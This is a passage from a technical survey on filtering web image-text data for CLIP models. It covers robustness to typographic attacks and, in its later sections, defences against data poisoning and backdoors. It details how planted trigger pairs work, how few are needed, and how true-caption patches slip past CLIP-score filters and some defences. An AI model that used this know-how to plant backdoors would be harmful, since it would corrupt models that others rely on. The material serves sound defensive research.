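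"Data Filtering Networks" describes a small CLIP model trained on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuned on MS-COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet. Using this model to filter CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs and keeping the top 15% produced DFN-2B. Human checking therefore influences the selection of web data indirectly, through the pairs used to train the filter.

DataComp's medium pool, with 128 million pairs and a ViT-B/32, allows a comparison of all these filters.

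| Filter | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| CLIP score | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| Sieve | 29.4% | 25.0% |
| Sieve averaged with CLIP score | 30.3% | 25.4% |
| T-MARS | 33.0% | 27.0% |
| Data filtering network | 37.1% | 29.8% |

The ranking is the same in both columns. Again, no filter raises the share of accuracy that models keep on shifted images, which falls slightly from 86% without filtering to 80% with the best filter. On the largest pool, a ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B scored 81.4% on ImageNet and 68.8% on shifted images, compared with 79.2% and 67.9% for DataComp-1B, which Gadre and colleagues built by combining the image-based and CLIP-score filters.

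Models trained on DFN-2B also lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal's uncommon backgrounds than models trained on LAION-2B. SCAM doesn't include the DFN-2B models, so their resistance to typographic attacks is harder to judge. Fang and colleagues started their filter from the weights of an OpenAI model, so it could have inherited that model's strong response to printed words. In a test on the large pool, training the filter from scratch lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 points, so a developer worried about this could avoid OpenAI's weights with little loss of accuracy.

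### Balancing topics and rewriting captions

MetaCLIP's builders don't score pairs at all. As Fang and colleagues describe it, they select by keyword and then balance the result, in the way OpenAI chose the data for the original CLIP. The first step keeps pairs whose text contains an entry from a long list of concepts. The second limits how many pairs each entry contributes. If an entry has $n$ matching pairs and the limit is $t$, each pair stays with probability

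$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{t}{n}\right)$$

With OpenAI's limit of 20,000 captions per listed word, the filter keeps 1% of the captions for a word that matches 2 million, and all of them for a word that matches 5,000. This protects rare concepts and removes captions such as "BK-2041-R", which contain no listed word. But the filter does not compare captions with images, so a photograph of a cat captioned "bicycle" can pass, as can a book cover captioned with its title if the title contains a listed word.

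The resulting models are accurate. A ViT-H/14 trained on MetaCLIP data scored 80.5% on ImageNet and 70.0% on shifted images, and one trained on the larger DFN-5B at a slightly higher resolution scored 84.4% and 73.8%. Both models were 87% as accurate on shifted images as on ImageNet.

Recaptioning keeps the image and replaces its text. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, used a captioning model to write new text for web images, then used CLIP scores to choose among the new pairs. This saves images with useless alt-text, which any filter would have to discard. Maini and colleagues report that on DataComp's medium pool, T-MARS matched this method on average and beat it by more than two points on ImageNet, even though T-MARS only deletes pairs.

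The advantage of generated captions also shrinks as datasets grow. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because captioning models use far fewer distinct nouns and phrases than people on the web do. In Santurkar and colleagues' experiment with Flickr photographs, picking among five generated captions for each image worked better than using one, which is consistent with this explanation.

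Later recaptioning projects have mostly had other aims. Re-LAION-Caption 19M (2025) and MONET (2026) provide longer captions for training image generators to produce pictures that follow the user's description. The 2026 audit of rewritten Conceptual 12M captions checked only whether the images support the captions. None of this work shows how a recaptioned dataset affects an attack.

Rewriting captions could either improve or reduce robustness. A description such as "a book with a red cover" doesn't train a model to read the title, but a captioning model that transcribes signs and labels would produce new parrot captions. Qraitem and colleagues suggest captions that explain the role of a logo or piece of text in the picture, so that the model doesn't have to treat it as the subject.

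Results on SCAM, the set of photographs with handwritten notes, may suggest that rewriting captions improves robustness. SCAM tested a ViT-H/14 listed as "metaclip_altogether", probably the version that MetaCLIP's developers trained on rewritten alt-texts. This model chose the object over the written word 66.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a MetaCLIP model with the same architecture and ordinary captions. When the words were in a computer font, the scores were 52.9% and 43.4%. One pair of models is weak evidence, and rewriting may not be the only difference between them.

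### Filters compared under attack

Westerhoff and colleagues provide a much better comparison for filtering. They tested seven ViT-B/16 models whose training data came from the same 1.28 billion CommonPool pairs, with the filters described above. All seven recognised at least 97% of the objects when the note was blank. The table adds the ImageNet accuracy that Gadre and colleagues measured for each filter.

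| Filter | ImageNet | Handwritten word | Computer-font word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| Basic | 51.6% | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| Text-based | 56.1% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| Image-based | 57.2% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| LAION-style | 55.3% | 79.2% | 65.7% |
| CLIP score | 57.8% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| Image-based and CLIP score | 63.1% | 80.1% | 69.5% |

Filtering by CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy by 12 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 18 points. The three filters that ignore the CLIP score did no harm and may have helped a little. With 1,162 photographs and one trained model per filter, differences of less than about three points could be due to chance, but the 18-point drop is far too large to be.

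The text-based filter keeps captions that mention an ImageNet class, such as "teapot" or "beagle". Despite its name, it doesn't look for text in images. The captions it keeps may accompany ordinary photographs more often than posters or book covers, which would give the model fewer chances to learn from printed words. The image-based filter presumably has the same effect, since ImageNet's photographs contain little writing.

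Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the CLIP-score filter passes on the weakness of the model that does the scoring. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 itself picks the object in only 40.1% of the photographs with handwritten notes. It responds strongly to printed words, so it gives high scores to images that contain the words of their captions, and those pairs make up more of the new training set. If parrot captions are a share $q$ of the pool, the filter keeps a share $k_p$ of them, and it keeps a share $k$ of all pairs, their share afterwards is

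$$q' = q\,\frac{k_p}{k}$$

Suppose a fifth of the pairs in a pool have parrot captions, and the filter keeps 60% of those pairs but only 30% of the pool overall. Parrot captions then make up 40% of the filtered data. The next model learns to read text in images from data with twice the original share of parrot captions, and a developer who uses that model as a filter could raise the share again. These figures are illustrative, since the published tests measure the models' accuracy and not the share of parrot captions before and after filtering.

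The filter can't be the original source of the problem, though. Neither OpenAI's training data nor MetaCLIP was filtered by CLIP score, yet OpenAI's models do worst on SCAM. With a ViT-B/16, a model trained on 400 million MetaCLIP pairs scored 58.7% on the handwritten notes, worse than the 69% for LAION-400M. With a ViT-B/32, MetaCLIP did better, scoring 77.0% to LAION-400M's 63.5%. Ordinary web captions evidently repeat the text in their images often enough to teach a model to read, and a CLIP-score filter can increase the share of captions that do.

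### Whether weaker models simply read less

Another explanation is that filtering just produces better models, which are better at reading. Some of the evidence fits. For example, the models trained on CommonPool's medium pool hardly react to written words, including one trained on data filtered by CLIP score, which scored 91.3% with the note blank and 90.7% with the handwritten word. These models reach at most 30% on ImageNet and never acquired a habit of reading, so filtering couldn't worsen it.

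The explanation fails on the large pool, where the text-based, image-based and CLIP-score filters all give models with 56% to 58% ImageNet accuracy, but the CLIP-score model does about 20 points worse under attack. Combining the image-based and CLIP-score filters gives the most accurate model, and it resists the notes better than the model from the CLIP-score filter alone.

The text-free LAION model also suggests that good object recognition doesn't require learning to read. It is three times as accurate on ImageNet as the model trained on CommonPool's medium pool, but its similarity between printed words and text is lower (0.163 against 0.268). However, similarities from different models aren't strictly comparable, and matching a word on a blank background isn't the same as being fooled by one.

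Scale still matters in the results for the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs. The models trained on this pool use the larger ViT-L/14, and all recognised more than 99% of the objects when the note was blank. RTA-100 is the older collection of photographs with misleading words.

| Filter | ImageNet | SCAM, handwritten | SCAM, computer font | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 65.8% |
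| LAION-style | 75.5% | 74.9% | 59.1% | 67.4% |
| CLIP score | 76.4% | 57.6% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Image-based and CLIP score | 79.2% | 60.4% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

Without any filter, accuracy on the handwritten notes is 14 points lower than on the large pool. A bigger network with ten times as much training learns to read even from raw web data. So the rival explanation is partly right, because reading improves with scale, but the choice of filter has an additional effect of similar size.

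The LAION-style filter has an inconsistent effect. On the large pool, it lowered the score on handwritten notes by nine points. Here it makes no difference on those notes or on RTA-100, although it still lowers the score on computer-font words by almost ten points. The CLIP-score filter lowers the score on the handwritten notes by 17 points. Both filters rely on a CLIP model from OpenAI, so it would be too strong to claim that every such filter makes a model easier to fool with real handwriting.

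The scoring model may explain the difference. The LAION-style filter uses OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which picks the object in 60.8% of the SCAM photographs, compared with 40.1% for the other filter's ViT-L/14. A scoring model that responds less to printed words should favour parrot captions less. But the LAION-style filter also keeps only English captions and a third as many pairs, and nobody has tested these differences separately. SCAM also includes no text-based or image-based models at this scale, so their advantage may not hold with the extra training.

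### Why DataComp barely helps against logos

Qraitem and colleagues found that models trained on DataComp resisted added logos and stray text only slightly better than models trained on LAION, which they call uncurated. Curation therefore seems to make little difference against these attacks. The researchers conclude that DataComp's filters select for image quality and similarity to benchmarks, and so leave in the text and graphics that attackers exploit.

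That explanation is plausible, but LAION is curated too, since both datasets went through a CLIP-score filter. SCAM also found little difference between them. With a ViT-B/16, models trained on DataComp-1B and LAION-2B scored 68.4% and 69.2% on handwritten notes. The large differences appear only in comparisons with CommonPool data that no CLIP model has scored, which Qraitem and colleagues didn't test. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that filtering has a large effect on typographic attacks, or that a different filter would help against logos.

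### What else the filters remove

All of these filters also discard good pairs. T-MARS dropped 76 of the 234 hand-sorted pairs in which the picture matched the caption and contained no text, because their scores were low. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that CLIP gives low scores to correct pairs if it rarely saw similar ones in training, which would include the Sphinx photograph. Filtering by these scores makes rare subjects even rarer in the dataset, while MetaCLIP's balancing protects them.

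Filters that favour ImageNet's classes can make a model worse at tasks that ImageNet doesn't measure. On the large pool, the text-based filter raised ImageNet accuracy by ten points but lowered the average score for matching images with full captions from 41.9% to 35.2%. The CLIP-score filter raised that score to 46.6%, and Sieve raised it to 52.0%. The text-based filter did worst on this task despite doing best against handwritten notes, probably because it discarded captions about anything outside a fixed list. Developers who want CLIP for image search would have reason to reject it.

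Filtering or rewriting captions can also affect a model's ability to read. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that captions images and answers questions about them, on samples of 3 million LAION pairs, then fine-tuned it for each task.

| Pretraining images | Questions about printed text (TextVQA) | Finding images with text (TextCaps) | Finding ordinary photographs (MS-COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
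| Random | 15.4% | 56.3% | 48.9% |
| Without printed text | 13.7% | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| With printed text only | 19.1% | 70.1% | 42.9% |

Leaving out printed text gained one point on ordinary photographs and lost 25 points on images where the text matters. Sieve, which has no rule about text, also did worse than a CLIP-score filter on tests that involve reading digits or sentences in images, though averaging the two scores closed most of the gap. A system that must read labels, signs or documents needs training images that contain text. It would also need training that teaches it to read a word without mistaking the word for the object, and none of these filters selects for that.

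## Defences against planted pairs

Developers use duplicate checks and CLIP-score filters to remove accidental junk from web data. Planted pairs are harder to remove because an attacker chooses them, and a few hundred that get through can be enough for an attack. Researchers have measured how many planted pairs an ordinary filter catches, and have designed defences specifically against poisoning. These defences usually work well in their creators' tests and less well when other groups test them. Most of the creators' tests use datasets of 1 to 3 million pairs.

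### What ordinary filters catch

The papers that introduced the main defences don't measure how many planted pairs a duplicate check removes. Such a check would probably find few of the pairs in a backdoor attack, because the trigger appears on many different pictures.

A CLIP-score filter is more likely to catch planted pairs if their captions are false. *CleanCLIP* tested this by planting 1,500 backdoor pairs with captions about bananas among the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. The researchers scored every pair with OpenAI's released CLIP, which had never trained on the trigger, and flagged the 10,000 lowest-scoring pairs. This caught 65% of the planted pairs when the trigger was a visible patch and 54% when it was a faint overlay on the whole picture.

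More than 500 planted pairs went undetected in each case, and the same paper reports that 75 are enough for an attack to succeed 95% of the time. The attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time, even though training also pushed the flagged images and their captions apart. However, 10,000 pairs are only 0.3% of the dataset, whereas LAION's filter removed about 90% of its candidates. A stricter cut-off would catch more planted pairs, but the paper doesn't report how many.

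In another version of the attack, the researchers put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. The filter caught 3 of the 1,500 patched pictures. Their captions are true, so checking whether text and image match can't expose them.

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* describes a test in which the scoring model had been trained on the poisoned data for one epoch (one pass through the dataset). The researchers knew which pairs they had planted, so they could set the cut-off to remove a chosen share of them. The table shows how many clean pairs each cut-off also removed from a dataset of one million pairs.

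| Planted pairs removed | Clean pairs lost, 0.005% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15.7% | 44.3% | 98.3% |
| 85% | 23.3% | 62.3% | 98.9% |
| 95% | 38.1% | 87.7% | 99.6% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the researchers retrained the model after filtering out 75% or 85% of the planted pairs. Targeted attacks still succeeded more than half the time, compared with 94% without the filter. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the filter was useless because the scoring model had learned to match the false pairs.

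RoCLIP and CleanCLIP differ on how this learning proceeds. In RoCLIP, the similarity of planted pairs rises more slowly than that of clean pairs early in training, while in CleanCLIP it rises much faster. This may be because RoCLIP plots a targeted attack and CleanCLIP plots backdoors. A planted pair can have an unusually low or unusually high score, depending on the attack, the scoring model and when the developer measures it. CleanCLIP also tests flagging the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs partway through training. This caught 368 of 1,000 planted pairs for one trigger and 168 for another, and both attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

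### Training that doesn't trust every pair

RoCLIP changes training so that an image doesn't always have to match its own caption. It keeps a pool of randomly chosen captions, equal to about 2% of the dataset, and continually replaces the oldest ones. In every third epoch, it matches each image to the caption in the pool whose embedding is closest to the image's. In the other epochs, it uses the image's own caption. It also randomly alters the images and the wording of the captions.

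Suppose an attacker pairs a photograph of a dog with captions about basketball. Early in training, the photograph still lies near other photographs of dogs, so the closest caption in the pool is probably about a dog. A clean photograph of a dog also gets a caption about another dog, and loses only the details in its original caption.

With one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP cut successful targeted attacks from 15 of 16 images to 2, with 50 planted pairs per image (0.005% of the data). It cut the success rate of a backdoor with 150 planted pairs from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%. Using the pool every second epoch kept the success rate of targeted attacks to 12.5% even with 1% of the data poisoned, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 21.3%.

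Much of this protection may come from the random alterations. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs and without the pool, the alterations lowered the success rate of targeted attacks from 75% to 12.5% and that of the backdoor from 42% to 0.3%. They also improved the image features, while the pool made those features slightly worse.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, replaced the pool with a method called SafeCLIP, which tries to sort the pairs before the model learns from them:

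1. For five epochs, the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on texts. Pictures of dogs move towards other pictures of dogs, and captions about basketball towards other captions about basketball.
2. The model trains on all the pairs once with the ordinary CLIP loss, at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This links large groups of images and texts without fitting individual pairs.
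3. The software fits two overlapping bell curves to the pairs' similarity scores. A pair counts as safe if it belongs to the higher-scoring curve with a probability above 90%.
4. The CLIP loss then applies only to the safe pairs. Images and texts from the risky pairs continue to train separately, and the safe set grows by 1% of the data each epoch.

In the one-million-pair dataset, the first safe set contained 11% of the pairs and had a poisoning rate of 0.000375%, down from 0.05%. The slow pass in step 2 needs careful timing. About 0.09% of the planted pairs ended up in the safe set after one slow pass, compared with 12% after none and 7% after two.

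On all 3 million pairs, at poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.15%, SafeCLIP lowered the success rate of targeted attacks from 94% to 0%. It also lowered the success rates of four kinds of backdoor attack, which had ranged from 58% to 100%, to at most 0.3%. ImageNet accuracy fell from 19.4% to 18.2%, and training took about 30% longer. The researchers state that the sorting stops working well when attackers poison 0.5% of the data.

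### Repairing a model after training

CleanCLIP is for developers who already have a poisoned model. It trains the model further on 100,000 clean pairs and combines two losses:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SS}}$$

$L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the usual loss, which matches images to captions. $L_{\text{SS}}$ matches each image to an altered copy of itself and each caption to a reworded copy. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them. The table gives results for models that had trained on 3 million pairs, of which 1,500 (0.05%) were planted.

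| Further training on clean pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Patch attack succeeds | Overlay attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Images matched to captions | 18.5% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Images and captions trained separately | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1% | 10.5% | 9.8% |

The accuracies are for the models with the patch backdoor. Clean captions alone barely affected either backdoor, presumably because no clean picture contains the trigger, so nothing contradicts the false association. Separate training removed the false association but also damaged the correct ones between images and text.

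RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP all deliberately weaken the link between image and caption, because the false information in a planted pair lies in that link. Such a pair can consist of an ordinary picture with a small patch and an ordinary sentence about bananas. Neither is suspicious alone, but CLIP's loss trains the model to match them. The model also gets its useful knowledge from the link between images and captions, so weakening it too much lowers accuracy.

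Adding separate training isn't enough if the model keeps learning from the planted pairs. CleanCLIP reports that when a model was trained on poisoned data with both losses from the start, the patch attack still succeeded 91% of the time and the overlay attack 99%. SafeCLIP avoids this by excluding risky pairs from the CLIP loss. CleanCLIP instead needs a clean dataset, and the paper assumes that its 2022 copy of Conceptual Captions was clean. With pairs from MS-COCO, which has human-written captions, average attack success fell to 10%, but accuracy dropped from 19% to 15%.

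Attackers can also plant backdoors in networks that train on images alone, so the pairing of images with captions isn't the only weakness. Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP against an attack of this kind and report that it never succeeded. But the test was fairly easy, because they poisoned at most 0.15% of the data, and in earlier experiments by Saha and colleagues such a backdoor worked at 0.5% and nearly disappeared at 0.05%.

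### Finding planted pairs by their neighbours

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* takes a different approach, which is to let the model learn the backdoor and then use its embeddings to find the planted pairs. Pictures with the trigger lie close to one another but far from everything else. The detector takes a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compares how isolated each image is with how isolated its neighbours are. One version of the score is

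$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of $k$ embeddings nearest to image $q$, and $d_k(q)$ is the distance from $q$ to the $k$-th nearest. The researchers use $k = 16$. If $d_k$ is 0.9 for a patched image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. An ordinary image scores about 1.

The method relies on planted pairs being rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch seldom contains more than one, so the planted pair's nearest neighbours are clean and distant. At 10%, a batch contains about 200 planted pairs, which are close neighbours of each other, and the score worked poorly until the researchers raised $k$ to 256.

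When 0.01% of the 2.3 million pairs were planted, or about 230, the detector scored a planted pair with a patch higher than a random clean pair 99.9% of the time. Catching 95% of the planted pairs would mean also flagging about 5,800 clean pairs, or 0.25% of the clean data. The detector did worse with a vision transformer than with a ResNet-50, particularly when the captions of the patched pictures were true. The researchers therefore suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other model on what remains.

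They also removed the 10% of pairs that scored highest on a refined version of the formula, then retrained CLIP. The table compares this with the other defences that work during training. The accuracies are for the patch attack, and the other figures are attack success rates.

| Defence | ImageNet accuracy | Patch | Patch, true captions | Overlay | One target image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 75.9% | 100% |
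| RoCLIP | 12.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 100% |
| SafeCLIP | 17.2% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Removing 10% and retraining | 16.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0% |

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP did much worse against some attacks here than in their creators' tests. The last column covers a single picture, whereas those tests used 16, so it shows only that both defences can fail. Training settings may also matter. This study's standard schedule was 30 epochs, while RoCLIP's creators recommend 24 because longer training makes attacks more likely to succeed. Still, developers who don't know which attack to expect can't easily rely on a defence that depends on such details.

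Removing 10% of the data lowered accuracy by less than a point. The highest-scoring clean pairs include useless ones, such as placeholders for missing images. Computing time is a bigger drawback. Scoring takes only 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but the developer must first train a model on the untrusted data, which took about 100 processor-hours, and then train another on the cleaned data.

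### Newer detectors and newer attacks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* that the CLIP scores of planted and clean pairs overlap substantially, so no single cut-off separates them well. Their method, CASCADE, uses CLIP scores only for a first sorting. It estimates a fitting caption's embedding from each image and measures the gap between that embedding's similarity to the image and the real caption's. The $q$ pairs with the largest gaps become a reference set of suspected plants.

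CASCADE then compares the captions of the uncertain pairs with that set, because planted captions tend to resemble one another. Let $\alpha$ be a caption's average distance from the captions in the reference set, and $\alpha_i$ the same measure for reference caption $i$ against the others. The method calculates

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\geq\alpha\}}{q+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the reference captions that lie at least as far from the rest as the new one does. It clears a pair as clean only if $p$ is at or below a chosen limit. With 99 reference captions and a limit of 0.05, at most four of them may be that far out. If the reference captions and a planted caption come from the same distribution, the chance of wrongly clearing the planted pair is at most 5%.

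This guarantee fails if the reference set consists mostly of ordinary mismatches, as it would in an unpoisoned dataset. Chen and his co-authors tested CASCADE on Conceptual Captions with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. To catch every planted pair, it had to flag an average of 5.8% of the clean ones, or about 170,000 in a dataset of 3 million. A patch backdoor can work with only 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, which would leave far fewer planted pairs for building the reference set.

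*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) and *GARD* (2026) also propose backdoor defences for models like CLIP.

A defence that works against known attacks may not protect against later ones. In November 2025, Yao and colleagues tested RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP against a new attack that works through the captions. Targeted poisoning succeeded 54% to 83% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% without a defence. An older attack succeeded 17% to 58% of the time against the same defences. Yao and colleagues trained with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP for only 10 epochs, far fewer than the defences' creators did, which may have affected the results.

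### The scale of the tests and the role of human checking

Most of these results come from datasets of 1 to 3 million pairs, and 3 million is about 0.05% of LAION-5B. Models trained on them reach less than 20% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76% for OpenAI's best original CLIP model. The neighbourhood detector also worked on the larger Conceptual 12M, ranking patched pairs above clean ones 99.5% of the time.

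The CleanCLIP researchers also tested one much stronger model, an OpenAI CLIP trained on 400 million pairs. They planted a backdoor by training the model further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. CleanCLIP lowered the attack's success rate from 95% to 17%, and the model's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.0%. But the model learned this backdoor after its original training and from a small dataset, so the test doesn't show whether CleanCLIP could remove one learned during the original training.

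Larger datasets could make some defences more effective. After CleanCLIP, the patch attack with 1,500 planted pairs succeeded 25% of the time when the original dataset had 500,000 pairs, but 8% of the time when it had 3 million. For SafeCLIP, the evidence is mixed. The poisoning rate in its first safe set fell from 0.0018% to 0.0004% when the dataset grew from 100,000 pairs to a million, then rose to 0.0006% at 3 million.

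None of these defence papers measures how many planted examples human reviewers like ImageNet's would catch. Reviewers would probably reject an obviously false label, but they could miss a pattern on correctly labelled pictures, as they missed the watermarks on ImageNet's "carton" images. Like human review, the CLIP-score filter checks whether the text fits the picture, so it missed almost all the patched pictures with true captions.

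A small labelled dataset can still help repair a model trained on web data. The CleanCLIP researchers further trained poisoned image encoders as ordinary classifiers on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images. Attack success fell to between 0% and 0.2%, and accuracy rose to about 41%. The resulting classifier only handles a fixed list of classes, so this doesn't help developers who need zero-shot classification. The training also has to update the encoder itself. When the researchers kept a poisoned encoder fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it with clean ImageNet data, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

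Checking a web dataset as large as LAION-5B by hand would take about 4,900 person-years if three people each spent two seconds on every pair. Reviewers could instead check only the pairs that a detector flags. If the neighbourhood detector still flagged 0.25% of clean pairs at that scale, they would have about 15 million to check, which would take about 12 person-years. They would also need instructions to look for repeated patterns, since a patched picture with a true caption would otherwise pass.
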